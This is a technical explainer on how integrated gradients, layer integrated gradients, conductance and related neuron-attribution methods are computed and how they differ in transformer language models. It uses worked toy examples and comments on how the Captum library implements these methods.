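# Layer integrated gradients and conductance in transformer language models

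## What does integrated gradients measure, and what can it be applied to inside a transformer?

Integrated gradients (IG) divides the output of a neural network among its inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to find out which pixels of an image, or which words of a question, had led a network to its answer. IG gives each input number a score, which is positive if that number raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Interpretability researchers have since applied the method inside networks to score hidden states and single neurons. Much of that work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

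### From text to logit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. It uses phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", which a competent model continues with "have", not "has", to agree with "secretaries", even though that noun comes three words before the end of the phrase.

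A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its token ID, an integer that gives the token's place in a fixed vocabulary. The example becomes five integers. The model then looks up each ID in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers per vocabulary entry. The row it finds is the token's embedding, a vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ with $d_{\mathrm{model}}$ coordinates. (Some models, BERT among them, add position and segment embeddings at this stage.)

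From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, and layer $i$ adds to it twice:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}, \qquad \mathbf{r}^{(0)} = \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Only attention moves information between positions. At each position, it mixes vectors from that position and earlier ones, so the plural of "secretaries" can reach the position of "cars", where the model has to predict the verb. The MLP block processes each position separately. It maps the vector to a wider one and applies a nonlinear function to get the MLP activation, whose coordinates are the neurons. A final matrix projects the activation back to the width of the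 residual stream to give the MLP output.

The idea of a stream to which every block adds comes from a 2021 article by Elhage and colleagues in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability series. Each block works on a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the original, as the update equations in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) show. The stream is therefore an exact sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far, but doubling one of those outputs may not double its effect on the prediction.

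After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. A higher logit means a more probable token. IG needs a single number to explain, and Arora and colleagues use the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. This is a sensible choice because adding a constant to all logits changes neither the difference nor any probability. It does change each individual logit, so the value of one logit means little by itself.

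### The formula

Let $F$ be the function from the inputs to that single number, $x$ the actual input, and $x'$ a baseline, meaning a neutral input that stands for the absence of whatever one wants to explain. Write $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues give input number $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \left(\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha\right)(x_i - x_i')$$

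Integrated gradients averages the slope of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in $x_i$ between them.

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the proof, which needs only the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the value of $F$ at point $\alpha$ on the line. Then $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all $i$ of the slope in $x_i$ times $(x_i - x_i')$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the change in output, $g(1) - g(0)$, on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

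The gradient at the input takes only one backward pass to compute, but it can miss an input's effect when the output saturates. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a small example, in which an input $x$ feeds a hidden unit $y = 2x$ and the output is $z = \min(y, 1)$. At $x = 1$, $y$ is 2 and the output is capped at 1. A small change in $x$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, and so is any score that multiplies by it. Yet the output is 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$, so the change in $x$ accounts for the whole increase to 1. IG instead averages the gradient from the baseline to the input, which is 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and 0 from there to 1, for an average of 1. Multiplying by the change in $x$, which is also 1, gives a score of 1, equal to the change in output.

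(The 2018 text prints "max" where it needs "min", and the 2019 conference version by Dhamdhere and colleagues repeats the slip. With "max" the output at $x = 1$ would be 2 and still rising, so nothing would saturate.)

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With five points in the example, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. Completeness requires a score of 1, so the convergence gap is 0.2. With 25 points the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5% on most of their networks, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Researchers who score hidden units often use fewer. Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes, and they cite imprecision as one reason they prefer a different method. A small gap is evidence that the sum approximates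 the integral well, but not that the baseline was well chosen.

Completeness also does not single out IG. Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total, but the path determines how that total is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so IG gives it a score of 1 and gives $x_2$ a score of 0. If $x_1$ instead rises to its full value before $x_2$ starts to rise, the output changes only while $x_2$ is rising, so $x_2$ gets the whole score. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over all such orders and gives each input one half.

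The argument for the straight line is a theorem that no other single path always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Still, Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of the two answers in the $\min$ example is "somewhat subjective". The choice of path matters more inside a network, because a straight line through the inputs is usually no longer straight at a hidden layer. Layer integrated gradients and conductance differ in how they handle this.

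### Why text pushes the method one layer in

Integrated gradients (IG) can't be applied directly to token IDs because, unlike pixel brightness, they have no meaningful intermediate values. If "cars" had the ID 4,000 and the padding token, which fills short texts out to a common length, had the ID 0, the halfway point would be token 2,000, an unrelated word. The embedding table lookup also has no gradient with respect to an integer ID. So even what people call input-level IG in a language model starts at the embedding layer. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, starts there in its tutorial on film reviews because token indices can't be scaled or subtracted. Its class for this is LayerIntegratedGradients, to which the user passes the embedding layer.

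Each token then has one score per embedding coordinate, and researchers usually sum these into a single score. The tutorial does so for a small convolutional network (not a transformer), using 500 steps and a baseline of padding tokens. On six short reviews, with network outputs from 0.07 to 0.96, the convergence gap is at most 0.0007. Before plotting, the code divides the token scores by their Euclidean norm, so the plotted scores no longer add up to the change in output.

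Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images, where black works well enough. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding. They acknowledge that no token has this embedding, but argue that training gives unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) reports that the padding token's embedding is the usual choice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT: zero, the mask token, the padding token, and the mean of all input embeddings. In each case, the tokens marking the start and end of the text keep their own embeddings, so the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is 0 at those positions and these tokens get a score of 0.

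None of these choices removes a deeper worry, which is that the points between two embeddings do not correspond to any word, and the model never saw them in training. *Discretized Integrated Gradients* addresses this by using a nonlinear path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". In its example, IG from a zero baseline gives nearly all the score to the first few tokens and very little to "Columbia", the word the answer depends on. The likely cause is the attention sink, the tendency of large models to direct much of their attention to the start of the text. However, the test used a zero baseline, 20 steps, and the length of each token's score vector instead of the signed sum. Lengths cannot be negative and do not add up to the change in output. The paper is also promoting a competing method. It gives good reason to distrust the zero baseline in large models,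 but weaker reason to abandon IG.

Using another sentence as the baseline avoids artificial baselines. Arora and colleagues pair each example with a counterfactual, here a version with a singular subject, which calls for "has". At the embeddings, four of the five tokens are identical in both sentences and get a score of 0, so completeness assigns the entire change in the logit difference to "secretaries", however the model processes it. Running the model on both sentences and subtracting one logit difference from the other would give the same result. IG is more informative in later layers, where attention has carried the difference between plural and singular to later positions. The hidden states at "near", "the" and "cars" then differ as well, and the scores begin to show where the model keeps the information.

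### Treating a hidden state as the input

In the formula, $x$ can be any vector that can vary continuously, not only the network's input, as long as there is a baseline value for the vector and a function from it to one number. The residual stream at any layer can serve as $x$, with the remaining layers as the function. Attention outputs, MLP activations and MLP outputs can too, but they carry only part of what later layers receive, because the rest of the stream goes around them.

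Choosing a baseline is again difficult because nobody knows what a neutral hidden state looks like. The usual choice is the hidden state the network produces when run on the baseline text, which is how Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* defines the starting point for layer integrated gradients. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses other baselines when applying IG separately to the attention and MLP steps within a single layer of BERT. Each step outputs many vectors, so the method first reduces them to one number using a squared-length (L2) measure. The most consistent results came from using the target token's own embedding as the baseline for attention, and either zero or the attention output at the start of the path as the baseline for the MLP.

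The function that IG is applied to can also change. *IG-Lens* (2026) skips the remaining layers and converts a hidden state directly into the probability of a chosen next token, using only the model's final normalisation and output matrix. It then applies IG to the segment from one layer's hidden state to the next. The path starts at the average state over the sequence and its segments join end to end, so the scores add up exactly to the final probability minus the probability at the starting point. Because the scores only reflect changes in this directly computed probability, a layer gets no credit for preparing something that a later layer uses if doing so doesn't change the probability itself.

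### Three questions that look alike

Captum's documentation sorts its attribution methods into three groups, which are commonly confused. Primary attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to the output, such as how much "secretaries" matters to the choice of "have" over "has". Layer attribution scores hidden units by their contribution to the output, such as how much a certain MLP neuron matters to that choice. Neuron attribution scores input features by their contribution to one hidden unit, such as how much "secretaries" drives that neuron. In this case, the neuron's activation replaces $F$, and the logits are not used. Surveys sometimes use only two categories. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for example, distinguishes input attribution from model component attribution, and neuron attribution does not clearly fit either.

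If "secretaries" strongly drives a neuron, and that neuron strongly raises the score of "have", it doesn't follow that "secretaries" raises the score of "have", even in a linear network. Suppose a network has two inputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 with baseline 0, two hidden units $u = 10a + b$ and $v = -a$, and output $0.1u + v$. The output simplifies to $0.1b$, so $a$ has no effect on it, even though $a$ supplies most of $u$ and $u$ raises the output.

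| Question | Scores |
|---|---|
| How much does each input matter to the output? | $a$: 0, $b$: 0.1 |
| How much does each unit matter to the output? | $u$: 1.1, $v$: −1 |
| How much does each input drive $u$? | $a$: 10, $b$: 1 |

Input $a$ is the main driver of $u$, and $u$ is the main reason the output is positive, yet $a$ has no net effect because it contributes +1 through $u$ and −1 through $v$. Seeing this cancellation requires knowing how much of each input's score passes through each unit, a quantity that Dhamdhere and colleagues named conductance.

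## How do layer integrated gradients and conductance differ?

Conductance and layer integrated gradients (layer IG) both score hidden units by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. In conductance, the model's input moves in a straight line, and the hidden layer's activations follow whatever curve the earlier layers produce. In layer IG, the activations move in a straight line. Both methods can account for the whole change in output, but they often divide it differently among the units.

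### Conductance for an input and a unit

Dhamdhere and colleagues start from input-level IG and split it with the chain rule. Suppose a hidden layer has units $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and the input can affect the output $F$ only through them. Then the slope of $F$ with respect to input $x_i$ is a sum with one term per unit: the slope of $F$ in $h_j$ times the slope of $h_j$ in $x_i$. The conductance of unit $j$ for input $i$ is the IG formula with only that unit's term:

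$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Both slopes are those at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, so they change as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Adding up over the inputs gives the unit's total conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x)$$

In the small linear network at the end of the previous section ($u = 10a + b$, $v = -a$, output $0.1u + v$, both inputs 1 with baseline 0), every slope is constant, so the conductance of $u$ for input $a$, for example, is $1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

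| Input | Through $u$ | Through $v$ | IG score of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total conductance of the unit | 1.1 | −1 | 0.1 |

Each row sums to an input's IG score, and each column sums to a unit's total conductance. The bottom right cell is the change in output.

Filling in this grid for a real network takes a lot of computation, because one backward pass gives the slopes of a single number with respect to thousands of inputs, but the grid needs the slopes of thousands of units. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add their own gradient operators to the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They found that the computation "didn't scale very well" and limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

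### The curve through the layer

Total conductance doesn't need the grid at all, as Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed. Their derivation takes three steps. Write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the moving input. Its coordinate $i$ changes at the constant rate $d\gamma_i/d\alpha = x_i - x_i'$, so the factor in front of each integral can go inside as a rate:

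$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The slope of $F$ in $h_j$ is the same whichever input $i$ one looks at, so it can come out of the sum:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right) d\alpha$$

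By the chain rule, the bracket is just the rate at which $h_j$ changes as the input moves:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance applies the path version of integrated gradients (IG) to a hidden layer instead of the input. It follows the curve that the layer's activations trace as the input moves in a straight line, multiplies the gradient by each small step along that curve, and adds up the products.

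A network with one input and two hidden units shows the curve at work. Let $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x^2$ and $F = h_1 h_2$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 1. The output also goes from 0 to 1. (Products of hidden quantities are common in transformers. Attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights, and the MLP blocks of Llama multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate.) When the input is at $\alpha$, the layer is at $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, a point on a parabola. The slope of $F$ in $h_1$ is then $h_2 = \alpha^2$, and $h_1$ moves at rate 1. The slope in $h_2$ is $h_1 = \alpha$, and $h_2$ moves at rate $2\alpha$. So

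$$\mathrm{Cond}^{1} = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{2} = \int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The second unit gets twice as much because it does most of its moving late, when $h_1$ is already large.

The two scores add up to 1, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds for any path, provided that all of the input's influence passes through the layer.

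### Adding it up in steps

To compute the integral, Shrikumar and colleagues take $n$ equal steps, with $x^{(k)} = x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')$, and multiply each change in activation by the slope at the end of the step:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}\left(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Ordinary gradient operators are enough for this, and the time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

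In the example, four steps give 0.469 for $h_1$ and 0.781 for $h_2$. These add up to 1.25, but completeness requires a total of 1. With 100 steps the total is 1.01, and with $n$ steps the convergence gap here is exactly $1/n$. The totals are too high because both slopes grow along the path, so the slope at the end of each step is higher than the average slope over that step.

Captum instead multiplies each change in activation by the slope at the start of the step. With four equal steps, this gives 0.75 for the same example, which is too low by the same amount. Captum also lets the user choose an integration rule. The default, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, is accurate because both its points and its weights are well chosen, but the conductance code uses only the points. The error therefore still shrinks only about as fast as $1/n$, and a user who wants a small gap has to use more than the default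 50 steps.

Averaging the slopes at the two ends of each step closes the gap in this example, at any number of steps. But with four steps, the individual scores are 0.344 and 0.656 instead of 0.333 and 0.667. A gap of zero means the total is right, but the individual scores can still be slightly off because errors in different units may cancel.

### A straight line inside the network

Layer IG cuts the network in two. Let $h$ be the layer's state on the real input, $h'$ its state on the baseline, and $G$ the part of the network that turns the layer's state into the output, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. Layer IG is ordinary IG applied to $G$:

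$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_j(x) = (h_j - h_j') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(h' + \alpha(h - h'))}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the layer's activations go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ in a straight line. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ both slopes are $\alpha$, so each unit gets $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$, and the total is again 1.

Conductance gives $h_2$ two thirds and layer IG gives it one half, and each method's attributions add up to the correct total. One argument for conductance is that it only visits states that some input produces, while layer IG's straight line passes through states that the network can't produce. Halfway along, layer IG evaluates the later layers at $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$, but $h_2$ has to be $\frac{1}{4}$ whenever $h_1$ is $\frac{1}{2}$. In a language model this advantage is weaker than it sounds, because the inputs along conductance's path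 are blends of embeddings that match no word.

Conductance has the drawback that a unit's score depends on the layers before it as well as the layers after it. If $h_2 = x^2$ is replaced with $h_2 = x$ and everything else is kept, layer IG doesn't change, because the layer's two end states and $G$ are the same as before. Conductance changes from $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{2}{3}$ to $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$, because $h_2$ now reaches its final value by a different route. This is a reason to prefer layer IG for studying what the later layers do with a given state. Conductance is better suited to following input-level scores through the network, since only conductance fills in the grid of inputs and units consistently.

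Conductance is harder to interpret when a unit has the same value at the baseline and the real input. Keep $h_1 = x$ and $F = h_1 h_2$, but let $h_2 = 4x(1 - x)$. Now $h_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then returns to 0 at the real input, so the output is 0 at both ends. Layer IG gives both units 0, but conductance gives $h_1$ a score of $+\frac{2}{3}$ and $h_2$ a score of $-\frac{2}{3}$. The score for $h_2$ is negative because $h_1$ is larger while $h_2$ falls than while it rises, so the fall lowers the output more than the rise increased it. In a language model, the same thing could happen to any neuron that fires only on the interpolated embeddings between the baseline and the text. Its conductance might be large even though it is inactive on both the baseline and the text, so the score would not describe what the neuron does on either.

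### What Captum's layer IG holds fixed

Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients class runs the model once on the input and once on the baseline, and stores the layer's state each time. At each integration step, it runs the whole model on the real input and overwrites the layer's output with a blend of the two stored states.

If the layer is the entire residual stream after some block, the overwriting replaces the whole input to the later layers, and the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the layer is only the output of an MLP block, the rest of the stream keeps its real values. The scores then add up to the change in $F$ from replacing only that block's output with its baseline value, which usually differs from $F(x) - F(x')$.

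Captum's convergence check always compares the sum of the scores with the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, even when part of the input's effect bypasses the layer. Take a network with output $x + x^2$, where $x^2$ stands for an MLP block and $x$ for the stream that goes around it. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 2. Layer IG and conductance both correctly give the $x^2$ unit a score of 1, so Captum reports a gap of 1 for either method, however many steps the user takes. A large gap at an MLP or attention block may therefore have nothing to do with the number of steps.

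If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zeros for the model's input, which in a language model consists of token IDs. The layer's baseline is then the state the model produces on a text made up entirely of token 0, not a zero vector. Token 0 is the padding token in BERT but an exclamation mark in GPT-2. The conductance class blends the model's input with the baseline, so a user has to give it embeddings instead of token IDs.

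### Cheaper relatives on the input path

At each step of the input path, conductance uses the slope of $F$ with respect to a unit and the change in that unit's activation. Internal influence and IG-inputs use the same slopes but treat the activation more simply.

Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, leaves the activation out. It is the average slope along the input path:

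$$\mathrm{IntInf}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the worked example this gives $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a layer's only hidden unit computes $f(x) = -x$ and the output copies it. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The slope of the output with respect to the unit is 1 throughout, so internal influence gives the unit +1 even though the output fell. Conductance multiplies the slope by the unit's change of −1, which gives −1. The +1 correctly describes the output's sensitivity to an increase in the unit, but it doesn't account for the output the network gave.

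Internal influence also depends on a unit's scale. If $h_2$ in the worked example were $10x^2$ and the output were $h_1 h_2 / 10$, the network would compute the same function. The internal influence of $h_2$ would drop from 0.5 to 0.05, while its conductance would stay at $\frac{2}{3}$.

IG-inputs, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024 for finding circuits in language models, repairs both faults. It multiplies the average slope by the unit's total change:

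$$\mathrm{IGinp}^{\,j}(x) = (h_j - h_j') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

With $f(x) = -x$ it correctly gives −1. In the worked example, both units change by exactly 1, so IG-inputs again gives $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$. These add up to $\frac{5}{6}$, which leaves a sixth of the output unattributed. Arora and colleagues, whose appendix compares several ways of applying IG inside a network, call the path integral in IG-inputs misspecified. They note that IG-inputs approximates conductance reasonably well if the unit changes at a fairly constant rate.

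Conductance is the average, along the path, of a unit's slope times its rate of change. IG-inputs is the average slope times the average rate of change. IG-inputs therefore falls short of conductance by the covariance between slope and rate of change. The unit $h_1$ changes at a constant rate, so its covariance is zero and the two methods agree. For $h_2$, slope and rate of change rise together, and the covariance is $\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$. In other networks the covariance can be negative, and IG-inputs then overestimates conductance.

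### Gradient times activation and IG-activations

Gradient times activation uses no path. It takes the slope at the real input and multiplies it by the unit's activation, or by the activation's difference from the baseline:

$$(h_j - h_j')\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial h_j}$$

In the example, both slopes at $x = 1$ are 1, so each unit gets an attribution of 1 and the total is 2, twice the output.

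The choice between activation and difference matters most when researchers compare two similar sentences. A neuron that is equally active on "The secretaries near the cars" and on the singular version scores 0 with the difference, but can score high with the plain activation.

Gradient times activation misses a unit whose effect has saturated, like the capped unit in the previous section, and it can also overshoot. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate overshooting with a unit $y = x$ and an output $\max(y - 1, 0)$, but they set the input just below 1, where the output is flat, so the gradient and the score are both correctly 0. The method does overshoot just above 1. At $x = 1.1$, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.1, which is 11 times the output, while conductance gives 0.1.

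IG-activations, from work on language model circuits by Marks and colleagues, blends a hidden unit's own activation instead of the input. Arora and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{IGact}^{\,j}(x) = (h_j - h_j') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x;\ \mathrm{do}\ h_j = h_j' + \alpha(h_j - h_j'))}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

where "do" means forcing the unit to a value while the model otherwise runs on the real input. In this formula only one unit moves and all others in its layer keep their real activations. In the example, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $h_2$ stays at 1, so the slope is 1 the whole way and $h_1$ gets 1. So does $h_2$, and the total is 2.

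If only one unit moves, however, the integral is the output on the real input minus the output with that unit set to its baseline value. One extra forward pass per unit gives this exactly, without gradients, and is the same as ablating the unit by giving it its value on another text. Researchers therefore probably don't compute the formula as written. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers at every token position, so the 10 backward passes that Arora and colleagues used are too few to give each neuron its own path, and many neurons must move together. If all the units of a component move together, IG-activations is the same as layer IG on that component and gives $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$ here. Comparing published IG-activations scores therefore requires checking the code to see how many units moved at once.

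### Which scores add up

| Method | What moves | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | the model's input | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer IG | the whole layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | the model's input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Internal influence | the model's input | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | one unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

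Only conductance and layer IG are complete, because both multiply each slope by the unit's step at the same point and move all the layer's units along a single path. IG-inputs takes its slopes from the curve but its steps from the straight line. One-at-a-time IG-activations uses a different path for each unit. For a product like $h_1 h_2$, setting either factor to 0 makes the output 0, so this method gives each unit full credit and counts the output twice in the total.

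The disagreement disappears if the rest of the network is linear in the layer. Each slope is then constant, and every method in the table except internal influence gives the slope times the unit's change (if gradient times activation uses the difference from the baseline). Dhamdhere and colleagues use this case as a sanity check on conductance: if the output is $a f_1 + b f_2$ for two hidden units $f_1$ and $f_2$, their conductances should be $a$ and $b$ times the changes in the two units, and they are. These methods differ only where later layers make units interact or have nonlinear effects, as attention, normalisation and MLP blocks all do.

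### Cost by layer

Conductance can be computed for every layer from a single input path. At each step, one forward pass gives the activations of all layers, and one backward pass gives the gradients of $F$ with respect to them. With 10 steps, 10 backward passes are enough for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This also holds for internal influence and IG-inputs, which use the same gradients.

Layer IG needs a separate path for each layer. Overwriting the state of layer 5 also changes the state of layer 6, so layer 6 can't move along its own straight line in the same run. With ten steps per layer, a 32-layer model needs 320 backward passes. Captum's layer IG class accepts a list of layers, but according to its documentation none of them may depend on another, which rules out successive transformer blocks. The passes for late layers could be shorter, since only the layers above have to run again,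 but Captum runs the whole model each time.

Captum's LayerConductance class takes only one layer per call, so its users don't get conductance's computational saving either. To compute all the layers from one path, they have to store the activations and gradients themselves. This isn't much work, because the sum that Shrikumar and colleagues give is short.

Gradient times activation needs the least compute, with one backward pass for all layers. DeepLIFT is also fast. It compares each activation with its baseline value and passes scores backwards by fixed rules instead of integrating. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues timed DeepLIFT at about 15 seconds, against 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. Ten times as many steps took less than twice as long, so most of the 564 seconds must have been overhead, and they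 say better batching would help. However, DeepLIFT's rules depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

The grid of inputs and units remains expensive, but there is a quick way to get one row of it, or the sum of several rows. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, ask which neurons are responsible for the score of a chosen part of the input, such as a face in a photograph. Let $S$ be the chosen inputs, and let $d$ be the vector with entries $x_i - x_i'$ for the inputs in $S$ and 0 for all others. Apart from a rescaling of the step, their sum is

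$$\mathrm{Cond}_S^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}\left(h_j\!\left(x^{(k)} + \tfrac{1}{n} d\right) - h_j(x^{(k)})\right)$$

At each point of the path, the method slightly changes only the chosen inputs and records how much each neuron changes. This takes one extra forward pass per step, regardless of the number of neurons. The paper suggests choosing $n$ large enough that the scores for $S$ and for the remaining inputs add up to the total conductance. It tests the method only on images. In a photograph with two traffic lights, removing the 1% of neurons that scored highest for one light shifted the IG scores to the other. In a language model, $S$ could be the embedding coordinates of one word, and the result would show which neurons carry that word's score.

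### Names that mislead

Shrikumar and colleagues called their way of computing conductance "Neuron Integrated Gradients", but Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients class does something else. According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page, it scores the model's inputs by how much they contribute to one neuron's activation. Captum's class for the method in the 2018 paper is LayerConductance. Each class computes the following for unit $u$ in the linear network above.

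| Captum class | What it scores | Result for $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance | each unit's total conductance | 1.1 |
| NeuronConductance | one unit's conductance, split by input | $a$: 1, $b$: 0.1 |
| NeuronIntegratedGradients | inputs, by how much they drive one unit | $a$: 10, $b$: 1 |
| LayerIntegratedGradients | each unit, by layer IG | 1.1 |
| InternalInfluence | each unit, by its average slope | 0.1 |
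| LayerGradientXActivation | each unit, by slope times activation | 1.1 |

LayerGradientXActivation takes no baseline. It multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, as Captum's *Layer Attribution* page explains. It matches conductance here only because the baseline activations are 0 and the network is linear. InternalInfluence uses a path through the model's inputs, although the same page describes it as similar to IG with the layer as the input, which could suggest a straight line through the layer. Multiplying the output of InternalInfluence by the change in activation gives IG-inputs.

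Research papers also use these names inconsistently. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls one baseline "Integrated Gradients", but the formula averages a component's gradient over blended inputs and multiplies it by the component's total change, so it is IG-inputs. The earlier paper on sparse neuron circuits labels one of its methods for scoring connections between neurons "IG-inp." and cites Hanna and colleagues, but its formula for these connections blends activations.

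Anyone copying formulas from that paper's appendix also needs to be careful. It restates the result of Shrikumar and colleagues with both the input and the layer moving in straight lines, the layer along $y' + \alpha(y - y')$. Taken literally, this multiplies slopes on the input path by the unit's constant total change, which again gives IG-inputs. The sum printed below it is the correct one for conductance. The appendix's sums for IG-inputs and IG-activations leave out the division by the number of steps, so scores computed from them would be too large by that factor, though the ranking of units would not change.

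### No theorem picks a winner

IG is popular partly because Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which include IG, meet all their conditions for a good attribution method. Such a method should be complete and linear, give 0 to any input that the function ignores, and depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false as stated. It relies on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about sharing costs, which assumes that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. In a neural network, the output can fall as an input increases, and attribution scores can be negative. Without the theorem's restrictions, paths that double back also meet the conditions. Such a path can give an input a negative score even when the function never falls as any input moves towards its real value,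 which no average over paths without reversals can do.

They repair the claim by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input get a negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values to their real ones. For functions with continuous gradients, they prove that a method meets this condition, is complete and linear, and gives ignored inputs a score of zero exactly when it is an average over paths along which no input reverses direction. They extend the result to networks with ReLU and max operations, as long as almost none of the paths run along the kinks. The straight line is only one such path. They also cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found other single paths that treat interchangeable inputs equally, so the symmetry argument for the straight line in the previous section is weaker than Sundararajan and colleagues made it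 appear.

These results apply to layer IG, because it is IG applied to the later part of the network, but they don't apply to conductance. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the curve traced by the layer's activations may reverse direction, and take this as a sign that paths with reversals are useful. Their main results include no uniqueness theorem for hidden neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't claim one either, saying only that conductance is "mathematically natural".

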